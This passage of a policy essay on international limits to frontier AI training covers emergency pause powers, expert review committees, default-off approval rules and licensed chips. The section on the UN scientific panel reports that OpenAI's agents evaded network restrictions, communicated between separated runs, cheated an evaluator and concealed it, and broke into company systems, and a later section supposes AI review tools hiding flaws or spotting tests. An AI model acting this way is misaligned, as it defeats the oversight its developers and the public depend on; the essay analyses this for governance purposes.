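An office that can stop the world's most valuable research projects would attract people who want to misuse it. A government could use it to hold back a rival, or a company could try to win over its officials. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their agreement could serve an authoritarian government, since the agreement would concentrate AI chips in known places, monitor training and track researchers.

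Their main reply is that the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that narrow powers, transparency and control by several states would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is persuasive to readers who think superintelligence is near and that its builders could control it. Anyone who doubts either point has much less reason to accept new surveillance of researchers.

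The vetoes that weaken the emergency power also limit its abuse. A Director-General who favoured China could not keep an American company's run paused, because the US government would veto the order. Removing that official would be harder, because both governments must agree to a recall and China could refuse. The book's draft handles this better, since a two-thirds majority can dismiss the official even if any one state objects.

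Companies that captured an official or small body would more likely influence what it permits than what it halts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, and an exemption can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP. The US or Chinese government could veto an exemption, but might not want to if its own industry benefited. States could reduce this risk with a narrow mandate that lets the official tighten rules alone but requires a vote for every exemption, as the book's draft does with a two-thirds majority.

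Access to confidential information creates another temptation. The technical body sees training code and data, and it must pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments. This lets each government check the other, but it also lets both see rival companies' methods. Under the book's draft, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. That would protect companies better, but a suspicious government would have to trust the agency's judgement.

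The legitimacy problem is greater for countries outside the Council. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees, so two governments could change every other member's duties. A country that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice and would have to give up its larger chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council can grow and can invite others to its debates, and that decisions are quicker with fewer parties. Speed is a good reason to let two governments review an emergency measure, but it doesn't explain why they alone should amend the agreement, which the whole membership could do more slowly.

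### Costly mistakes

An official who acts before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong. The night before Banco Popular was sold, Deloitte's estimates of its value ranged from €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. The EU's Single Resolution Board went ahead with the sale, and shareholders lost their entire investment.

EU law deals with this by allowing quick action followed by a careful check. An urgent valuation must include a margin for further losses, and an independent expert must replace it with a full one as soon as practicable. Another valuation compares what owners and creditors received with what they would have received in ordinary insolvency, and a fund can compensate those who did worse. Deloitte concluded that the investors would have been no better off in insolvency, and judges rejected their claims that its report was biased,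 Euronews (2023) reported.

This review took far longer than the decision. The EU's General Court did not uphold the sale until five years later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). In September 2025 judges were still deciding which older claims Santander had to honour, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Popular* (2025) records. The sale had taken effect on the first day, so nobody had to wait for the judges. A company whose training run was stopped could likewise receive money years later, but it could not get back its lead over competitors.

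However, a short pause need not ruin a company. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips remain useful for four years, leaving them idle for a month would waste about $65 million, but the company could instead use them to run existing models. The losses would reach billions if the pause lasted much longer, covered many data centres or let a competitor take the company's customers.

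A sunset clause limits the harm from an error by ending the measure unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Review allows others to correct the official sooner, as when the US government lifted its order on Anthropic's Fable 5 after 18 days. A narrow mandate keeps one mistake from stopping the whole industry. The draft by Scher and colleagues is weak on review. It has no court or compensation fund, and only governments can bring a dispute, so a developer with a good case would depend on its own government to argue it.

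Failing to pause can also be costly. If a pause costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent an accident costing $100 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the accident exceeds 1%. Requiring an official to be certain that an accident is coming would therefore be a poor rule, provided that the pause is short.

### Orders that a government ignores

FROB, Spain's bank resolution authority, carried out the Single Resolution Board's decision on Banco Popular the same day. But no international official has police who could enter a data centre to stop a training run, and the US or Chinese military might regard the run as essential to national security. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

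The draft agreement lets each state enforce it directly. If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. This is the fastest emergency power in the draft and has the weakest controls, because the Council needs consensus and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

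To make force less likely, the draft requires a government under suspicion to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Other parties also promise not to retaliate against a justified action. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its most advanced data centre. The provision might deter small countries from secret projects, but between the United States and China it could turn a dispute about one training run into a war.

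Narrow, temporary orders are a safer way to improve compliance. A government asked to pause one run for thirty days gives up much less than one asked to stop all frontier training indefinitely, and it knows when the pause will end. If the order applied to comparable runs in both countries, neither would fall behind by obeying. A government is also more likely to obey an order before contesting it if it knows it will get a prompt hearing. These measures would not persuade a government that believed the run would decide a war.

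### Emergencies that do not end

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed, and an AI official would face the same temptation. The public would blame an official who lifted a pause before an accident, but would seldom notice one who kept a safe model paused for too long. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body that orders a pause also decides when to end it, and only a veto can overrule it. If pauses expired each month unless renewed, the body would have to explain every month what still concerned it.

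Thirty days may be too short for complicated cases. OpenAI took longer than that to understand some of its own incidents in 2026, even with full access to its records. A developer could also delay the investigation until the pause expires. States could let the official renew a measure twice, with a published report each time, and require a vote after 90 days. Neither draft stops the official from letting a measure lapse and reissuing it without new evidence, so states would also have to forbid that.

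The agreement itself would be harder to end than the emergency power. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues want it to last for decades if necessary. They would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a record of several years of solving AI safety problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. But relaxing it would require the consent of both the US and Chinese governments, so either could keep the restrictions in force after most other countries wanted them to end.

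## Standing expert committees

An official who can stop a training run within a day still has to judge whether the run is dangerous. States could leave the technical part of that judgement to a standing expert committee. This saves time because states choose the members, agree on the rules and, ideally, arrange access to data before a case arrives. How much time this saves depends on what the members are allowed to do with their conclusions.

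Some committees only report on the science, which spares negotiators some arguments about facts, but governments still have to decide whether to act. Others advise on particular cases. This also saves the weeks it would take to find experts and collect evidence, but an official or council still has to accept or reject the advice. If the committee decides the case itself, governments don't have to instruct negotiators, bargain or vote. Politicians only write the mandate, appoint the members and enforce the decisions.

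### Advice on a single case: the WHO and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, give the WHO Director-General the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Before declaring one, the Director-General convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, who can only advise.

The committee on the new coronavirus met by teleconference on 22 January 2020. The members disagreed about whether the outbreak qualified as an emergency, so they advised against declaring one yet. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called them back the next day, after the authorities announced new containment measures in Wuhan, but they remained divided. China had 557 confirmed cases at the time. Several members thought it too early for a declaration because of its "restrictive and binary nature" (WHO, 2020), and the committee suggested an intermediate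 level of alert.

A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many, though wider testing may explain part of the rise. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them. On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared the emergency the same day, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020).

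The three meetings took less than 13 hours in total. Most of the delay came from waiting for clearer evidence, so faster procedures would have saved little time. Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January without the committee's support. He overruled another committee in July 2022, when he declared mpox an emergency although nine members opposed it and six were in favour. An official who overrules a committee can act sooner, but takes more of the blame if the experts turn out to be right.

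WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one, for diseases that spread widely, threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and need a coordinated response from whole governments. The Director-General still decides whether to declare an emergency. The amendments did not create the lower, earlier level of alert that the committee had asked for in 2020.

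An AI committee would probably hesitate in the same way if a halt were the only measure it could recommend. States could give it milder options that it could recommend on weaker evidence, such as more frequent reports or additional inspectors.

The committee also depended on others for its evidence and the response. Chinese officials presented the figures on China's outbreak, much as a developer would have to supply the facts about its own training run. On 30 January the members believed countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures, but WHO could not compel governments to take them, and many did little in February.

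### Reports before a decision: the ozone panels

Under the Montreal Protocol, parties have to reassess their controls on ozone-damaging chemicals at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year. One panel assesses the ozone layer, another the harm from ultraviolet radiation, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes. In 1989 the first assessment found that the cuts agreed two years earlier would not restore the ozone layer over Antarctica. That finding helped persuade the parties to adopt the London adjustment of 1990.

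The panel on substitutes also advises on requests for exemptions. Governments can ask for one when farmers have no good alternative to the pesticide methyl bromide. Specialists examine each request and recommend an amount, and the parties decide at their annual meeting. The process takes most of a year. In November 2003 the parties could not agree on the first exemptions, even with the specialists' advice, and had to hold an extra meeting the following March.

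These panels work well partly because the chemistry they assess changes slowly. If AI software efficiency doubles every six months, it rises 256-fold between assessments four years apart, and a report could be badly out of date before governments met to discuss it. Even between annual reports, efficiency would rise fourfold, or 16-fold if it doubled every three months, so an AI panel would need to publish whenever something important happened.

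### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has created a committee to report on the science of AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly decided to establish it on 22 September 2024. The Assembly took another eleven months to settle the panel's terms of reference, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres announced 40 proposed members on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. He chose them from more than 2,600 candidates.

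The Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States requested the vote and, along with Paraguay, voted against. The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July and its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, one day short of two years after the original decision.

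Almost 17 of those 24 months had passed before the Panel had any members. It then worked much faster, publishing its brief on the July attack on Hugging Face nine weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. This is good evidence for setting up a committee before anyone needs it, although nine weeks would still be too slow to stop a short training run.

The Panel's mandate limits what it can contribute to such a decision. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows the Panel to issue annual reports and additional briefs, requires them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and excludes military AI. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Skipping this step saves the AI Panel time, but governments can more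 easily ignore findings they never approved.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It reports that between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

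Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but raises a graver concern that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. According to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, making such agents more capable may strengthen the unwanted behaviour, because they get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

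The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it offered options rather than recommendations, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A council deciding whether to halt a particular run would therefore learn from the brief what to look for, but would still need someone to examine that run.

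Some specialists dispute the Panel's interpretation of the incident. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They warn against treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of human-like motives, and think companies' legal liability is already a sufficient basis for action.

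The two readings are partly compatible, since weak security can let an agent escape regardless of why it tries, but they lead to different remedies. If Tucker and colleagues are right, courts and national regulators could address much of the problem by making careless companies pay. Liability would be less useful against a harm too large for any company to compensate, a difficulty the brief raises. A committee ruling on a live case would face the same dispute with much less time to resolve it.

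Waiting for agreement is also risky. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the Panel's preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may get the evidence they need too late to act on it.

### Committees that decide, and their queues

A committee could save governments more time by ruling on cases itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a ten-member board approved emission-cutting projects in developing countries, which earned credits that richer countries could buy. An approval became final eight weeks after the request unless a government involved in the project or at least three board members asked for a review. The board approved more than 7,000 projects, far more than governments could have voted on individually. But refusing credits to a wind farm is much less controversial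 than stopping a frontier training run, so governments might insist on a veto over an AI committee.

Even without vetoes, the committee could fall behind. Suppose it has four review teams, and each needs 30 days per case. They clear about four cases a month, which is enough if three requests arrive a month. If requests rise to nine a month, the backlog grows by five each month. After six months, 30 cases are waiting, and a company that applies then waits seven and a half months before a team opens its file.

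If companies could keep training while they waited for a ruling, the backlog would undo most of the benefit of expert review. If research started at three times its ordinary pace and that pace doubled every three months, a wait of seven and a half months would increase the progress made before a ruling from 3.4 months' worth at the ordinary pace to more than six years' worth.

Delays would grow even before requests exceeded capacity. If three requests arrive each month at random times and review times vary widely around an average of 30 days, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 15 days. If requests rise by a fifth, to 3.6 a month, the average wait rises to about two months, even though the teams can still handle the average workload. A committee that has to act quickly therefore needs spare reviewers, whom its funders will see as wasteful in quiet months.

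Thirty days is close to the time outside evaluators have had to test frontier models. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and four weeks with GPT-5 before its release that August. OpenAI's release schedule largely determined these periods, so they do not show how long a thorough review would take. METR also tested models that already existed, whereas reviewers of a planned run would have to predict what the finished model could do, and perhaps check their prediction during training.

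Better models may also need longer tests. The UN Panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If a suitable test task takes a human expert two days now, it would take 16 days after three doublings, which is one to two years away. Companies may be the only ones with enough staff to design such tasks and check the answers.

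Nine requests a month would require at least nine review teams, plus some spare capacity. Hiring that many reviewers would be difficult because most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, as the Panel acknowledged in its preliminary report, and many of the people who have it work for the developers. Existing UN experts could not fill the gap. If the Panel's 40 members formed ten teams of four and spent one day in five on reviews, they would do the work of two full-time teams and clear about two cases a month.

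Conflicts of interest would reduce the number further. The UN Panel's members must disclose theirs, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. Even so, UNRIC reported that Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because of his alleged links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Members with such links would have to step aside from some cases if a committee ruled on individual companies.

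The teams could instead screen requests and examine only the most worrying ones in full. Four teams have 120 team-days a month. Screening nine requests for two days each would use 18 of those days and leave enough for about three full reviews. This would prevent a backlog if no more than three requests a month need a full review and two days are enough to recognise them. Two days might not be enough, because a company with something to hide would try to make its request look routine.

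### Experts as judges of when to relax limits

States might also ask experts to decide when limits on training can safely be relaxed. Scher and colleagues make expert agreement one of their conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a council of AI safety experts that would meet regularly and would have to approve any increase in the limit.

Finke points out that states could reject the council's judgement even if they trusted its members. One government might care most about unemployment and another about AI systems that escape human control. States as a group might also be more or less cautious than the experts. They would then see the council's decisions as a loss of sovereignty and might refuse to join the agreement.

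Agreement on the facts would not remove this problem. Suppose all the experts put the chance of relaxing a limit causing a catastrophe at 1%. A government that values the benefits at 2% of the harm from a catastrophe would relax the limit, while one that values them at 0.5% would not. The experts can estimate the probability, but their training does not qualify them to say how a country should weigh its economic growth against that harm.

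States could reduce the conflict by giving the council a narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems or whether a model has passed a specified test. Such conditions are easier to check, but companies would work hard to meet them whether or not the danger had fallen. Finke describes a security test in which hired testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a council that had approved the system after the first round would have been wrong.

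Finke's own recommendation leaves more to politicians. A new organisation, set up when the agreement starts, would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would have to accept these conditions before the agreement's fixed term ran out. This prevents experts from imposing conditions that the parties find too strict or too lax. But it also lets each government block the conditions, so Finke suggests that consent from only some of the parties might be enough.

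This division of labour seems sensible because relaxing a limit is seldom urgent. If experts take an extra six months, people wait longer for better medicines or cheaper software, a real loss but usually a recoverable one. Deciding whether an old limit is still strict enough is more urgent, because better software lets developers do more within any fixed FLOP limit. The experts would have to watch for this and warn governments quickly, even if nobody had asked to change the limit.

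### AI tools for the reviewers

If AI systems can speed up AI research, they can presumably also speed up its review. Suppose a team spends 30 days on a review, with 20 days for reading code, searching logs and running tests, and ten for questioning the company and reaching a judgement. AI tools that did the reading, searching and testing ten times as fast would cut the review to 12 days. Four teams could then clear ten cases a month, slightly more than the nine arriving. Even instant analysis would raise this only to 12 a month. A further doubling of requests would therefore create another backlog, unless reviewers also asked fewer questions or trusted the tools to judge.

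Reviewers would then be relying on the kind of system they were reviewing. Suppose human experts and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous cases. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if the AI reviewer fails in exactly the cases that deceive the humans. A model built with the same training methods as the one under review could well share its flaws. It might also conceal those flaws, if the UN Panel is right about how agents can behave.

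Checking the tool's work by hand would help, but perhaps too slowly. If the tool wrongly approves 5% of the cases it clears, people would need to recheck about 20 of them to have a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rechecking one case in ten, they would reach that number after 200 cases, which would take almost two years at nine a month. Rechecking half the cases would take less than five months, but would use up much of the time the tool saved. The committee could learn faster by giving the tool past cases with known dangers, though a capable model might recognise them as tests.

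Using tools from several developers would make shared errors less likely. But each company would worry about letting a rival's model read its training code, so the committee would have to run the tools on isolated computers under its own control. It could also use older models that people understand better. An older model might miss a subtle flaw in a newer one, but it could still search millions of log entries for unauthorised network connections, and people could then interpret the results.

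A different proposal could reduce the number of cases. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. An AI research agent designed this way would refuse to start a training run above the treaty's limit. For clear violations, there would be almost no decision delay, because the agent would refuse before anyone had to detect the run, meet or issue an order.

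People would still have to handle ambiguous cases. A treaty might restrict "uncontrollably rapid" research, and an agent applying those words would have to judge how fast is too fast. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could use the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or that states could set up special bodies to settle disputes, which would be expert committees with their own cases to decide.

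Governments would also need proof that every agent followed the treaty, even after its owner had retrained it. Compliance is hard to assume after the events at OpenAI, whose agents broke much simpler rules. The proposal is therefore more likely to supplement inspectors than to replace them. It also focuses on agents deployed by states and sets aside those of private companies, which conduct most frontier training.

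## Rules that keep training off unless it is approved

Emergency powers and expert committees can speed up a decision, but governments may still disagree. A deadlock keeps a training run from starting if the run needs approval, but lets it continue if halting it needs approval.

Suppose two governments must decide whether a training run goes ahead, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting it to. Both want it 49% of the time, both want to stop it 9% of the time, and they disagree the other 42%. The run goes ahead in 49% of cases if both must approve it, and in 91% if both must agree to stop it. The governments' opinions are the same under either rule, but the outcome differs whenever they disagree, because the default then applies.

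The default also determines who bears the burden of a slow decision. Under a halt rule, a body that takes six months to decide could allow more than three years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace if a fast feedback loop is running. Under an approval rule, the developer loses those six months, so it has a reason to hand over its evidence quickly and press its government for an answer. But if the approval rule covers only training, automated researchers could spend the six months improving the software for a larger run.

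### Four forms of the rule

The simplest rule requires developers to get approval before a training run. It suits large runs, which developers plan well in advance, but reviewers have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

Permission to train might last only 30 days at a time, with the developer submitting its results so far each time it reapplies, so reviewers can see how the model is developing. If governments can't agree on renewal, training stops when the permission expires. The length of the permission therefore limits how long training can continue after governments stop agreeing.

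States could also allow training until a trigger, such as a measured capability or a formal complaint, automatically restricts it. This interferes least with ordinary development, but it offers no protection before the trigger, and somebody has to notice that the condition has been met.

In the most ambitious version, chips stop working unless their authorisation is renewed. The hardware would then enforce the limit, whereas the other rules depend on a company or its government obeying them.

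### Inspection votes in two arms control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. Under *Article IX*, preparations begin as soon as the Director-General confirms that the request is complete. The 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection. The Council can continue to discuss the case, but this may not delay the inspectors.

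The Council normally works by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, according to *Executive Council*, a page from the OPCW, which carries out the convention. If inspections needed that majority, 28 members would have to vote in favour. Under the existing rule, an inspection could go ahead even with 30 members against it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. Any member may request an inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty*, 2026), but at least 30 of the treaty council's 51 members must vote for it. With 25 in favour, ten against and 16 abstaining, no inspection would happen. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against an inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it has the same effect as voting for one.

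No state has used either procedure. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, so nobody can request an inspection under it yet. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, and members have accused each other of violations without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes.

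A favourable default is thus of little use if nobody will start the process. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to present its evidence, and the Council later reviews whether that government abused its right to request one. Approval rules for training avoid this problem because the developer has to start the process by applying, so no government needs to accuse another.

Scher and colleagues base their draft agreement's challenge inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty, which go ahead unless they are voted down. Under the draft, the United States and China must instead both approve each inspection. They could not copy the treaty's voting rule unchanged because it excludes the two interested states. If the United States requested an inspection in China, nobody on the draft's initial two-member council could vote. The draft could still let every valid request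 go ahead, up to its limit of 20 inspections a year in each country.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2025, the UN Security Council used a default rule to get around a deadlock over sanctions on Iran. In 2015, Iran had agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which provided for the lifting of UN sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed any later proposal to restore them, so the resolution included a "snapback" procedure. Once it was triggered, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

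Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a significant breach. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Continued relief needed nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (RFE/RL, 2025), so any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the relief.

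France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's violations of the deal. They had to act soon because the arrangement was due to expire in October. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Guyana and South Korea abstained, and the other nine members voted against.

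China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, which would have delayed the snapback, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Their draft failed on 26 September, also by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day without the Council having to vote to reimpose them. Its two votes had been on whether to keep or extend the relief.

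Russia and its allies then disputed the vote's validity, arguing that the European governments had broken their own obligations under the deal and so had no right to use the procedure. In The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025), an analyst warned that some countries might enforce the sanctions while others rejected them. According to a later United Nations meeting summary, the UN Secretariat said that the sanctions applied again, and debate about the snapback continued. Iran planned to respond by suspending an agreement with the IAEA, so the automatic penalty also put inspectors' access at risk.

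States could write a similar rule for AI. Any member could complain that a developer had broken its safety conditions, and the developer's permission for large training runs would end after a few days unless the members voted to continue it. They wouldn't need an agreed measure of AI capability to start this procedure. But the US government could declare the complaint invalid, as Russia did with the European notice, and let the run continue. Sanctions can still hurt when only some states enforce them, because banks and traders in those states refuse business, but a halt to training in California would have no effect unless the United States enforced it.

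### Two signatures for a training run

The draft by Scher and colleagues applies a default-off rule to individual runs.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

Before a training run that needs approval, the government concerned sends the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. Inspectors from both countries visit the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The body can approve some small adjustments in advance, so engineers do not have to stop the run for each one. It can also examine copies of the model during training. The inspectors have no deadline, so training cannot begin if one of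 them never replies.

Frontier developers would seldom be able to apply for approval, because their training runs would exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP for a new run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times that much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they expect a limit set too high to do far more harm than one set too low. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

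The draft uses the same principle elsewhere. If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch the chips off. If the technical body cannot track the chips leaving a factory, production must stop. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to show only that a run lacked permission, which takes much less time than proving it was dangerous.

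The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thresholds but a different default for runs that need review. If its international agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may start. The agency can prevent this by sending a notice that extends the deadline, and it can do so as often as it likes, though governments can appeal against excessive delays.

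An overloaded agency would have to either postpone the applications it had no time to review, creating a growing queue, or let them proceed without review. Approval by silence is the more dangerous default when AI research speeds up, because a surge in applications would weaken review just when developers were making the fastest progress.

### Chips that need renewed permission

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments prevent training above an agreed amount of computation. The controls built into the chips would include caps on FLOP, fixed groups of chips that cannot join larger clusters, and offline licensing. Registers of chips and buyers, together with export and production controls, would help governments stop companies from getting around these controls.

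In a typical offline licensing scheme, a secure part of the chip counts how much work the chip has done. The owner loads a licence, a small file that carries the regulator's cryptographic signature and allows a certain amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence. The regulator can therefore stop the chip without a connection to the data centre, by not signing another licence.

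With 30-day licences, chips could keep running for up to 30 days after a government decided not to renew, and for 15 days on average. Weekly licences would cut the delay to a week at most, but an administrative error could then quickly shut down a data centre.

The licence could require signatures from several states. Finke mentions an arrangement in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Other designs could require only some of the keys. If each holder independently had a 90% chance of signing, a licence that needed two signatures out of two would be renewed 81% of the time, and one that needed three out of five would be renewed more than 99% of the time. The three-of-five design prevents a single hostile or absent keyholder from blocking renewal, but the chips could keep running even if the United States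 and China both refused to sign.

Scher and colleagues suggest harsher options for states that worry about a partner leaving the agreement. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each country permanently disable the other's large clusters. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The draft requires neither option, although it would let the technical body adopt remote deactivation as a verification method.

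The hardware these plans need is far from ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their mechanisms, especially those that modify chips, can't be used yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state trying to cheat in secret, though less secure versions might be possible within months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then, so they still expected it to take two to five more years. Making new chips with these controls would take more time. Refitting existing chips might take one or two years if governments already knew where those chips were.

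Older chips would remain a problem for some time. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if every new chip needed a licence, chips without one would make up only about 9% of that capacity after two years. But Scher and colleagues point out that a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they represent. The unlicensed chips could still be enough for many prohibited training runs.

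A simple licence also covers everything a chip does, not just training. Withholding it would stop other services that run on the same chips, perhaps including a hospital's software, so governments might renew it just to keep those services running. They would also worry that an enemy could disable their data centres in a war by stealing the signing key or exploiting a flaw in the lock. Chips that could detect prohibited training would let governments block it with less disruption to other services, but they would be harder to build.

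### Safe runs that wait

Every approval rule delays safe runs as well as dangerous ones. Suppose one run in 100 is dangerous, each review takes a month, and each month of delay costs $100 million. Delaying the 99 safe runs costs $9.9 billion. The reviews are worthwhile if they reliably stop a dangerous run that would do more than $9.9 billion in harm. If they catch only half of the dangerous runs, the harm has to be twice as large. An ordinary data breach would not justify this expense, but a pandemic caused by an engineered virus easily would.

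A ban that lasts for years could mean giving up far more of AI's benefits. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an agreement expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth. Scher and colleagues would keep some of the benefits by letting people use existing models, encouraging research on specific applications and allowing exemptions for fields such as medical technology. These measures would help a company building a system to read X-rays, but they would do less for patients if the best way to find new drugs turned out to be a more capable general model.

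### A veto used for advantage

A government could refuse a rival's training run to catch up. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a two-signature rule, China could reduce that lead by refusing American runs, without having to show that they were dangerous. The United States could refuse Chinese companies' runs in return, but the government with fewer applications waiting would lose less from such a dispute.

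The ban above 10^24 FLOP limits how much either side could gain by blocking the other, because neither may train a new frontier model. The temptation to block a rival's runs would be much greater under an agreement that allowed frontier runs with approval. States could require a government that refuses a run to give technical reasons from an agreed list, and let a panel from other countries review them. They could also approve comparable American and Chinese runs in pairs, so that a government that blocked its rival's run would also block one by its own companies.

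The two governments might instead approve runs too easily. Each might sign the other's applications to get its own approved, especially while expensive data centres stood idle. Reviewers might also become less careful after passing many safe runs. A default-off rule helps when the governments disagree, but it doesn't stop a run they both want, and other countries would share the risk without having a vote. A second team could recheck a random sample of approvals to see whether the first team was becoming careless.

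### Runs that nobody declares

A developer that expects a refusal may train in secret instead of applying for approval. A default-off rule makes this more tempting, because a hidden project can advance while honest competitors wait for a decision.

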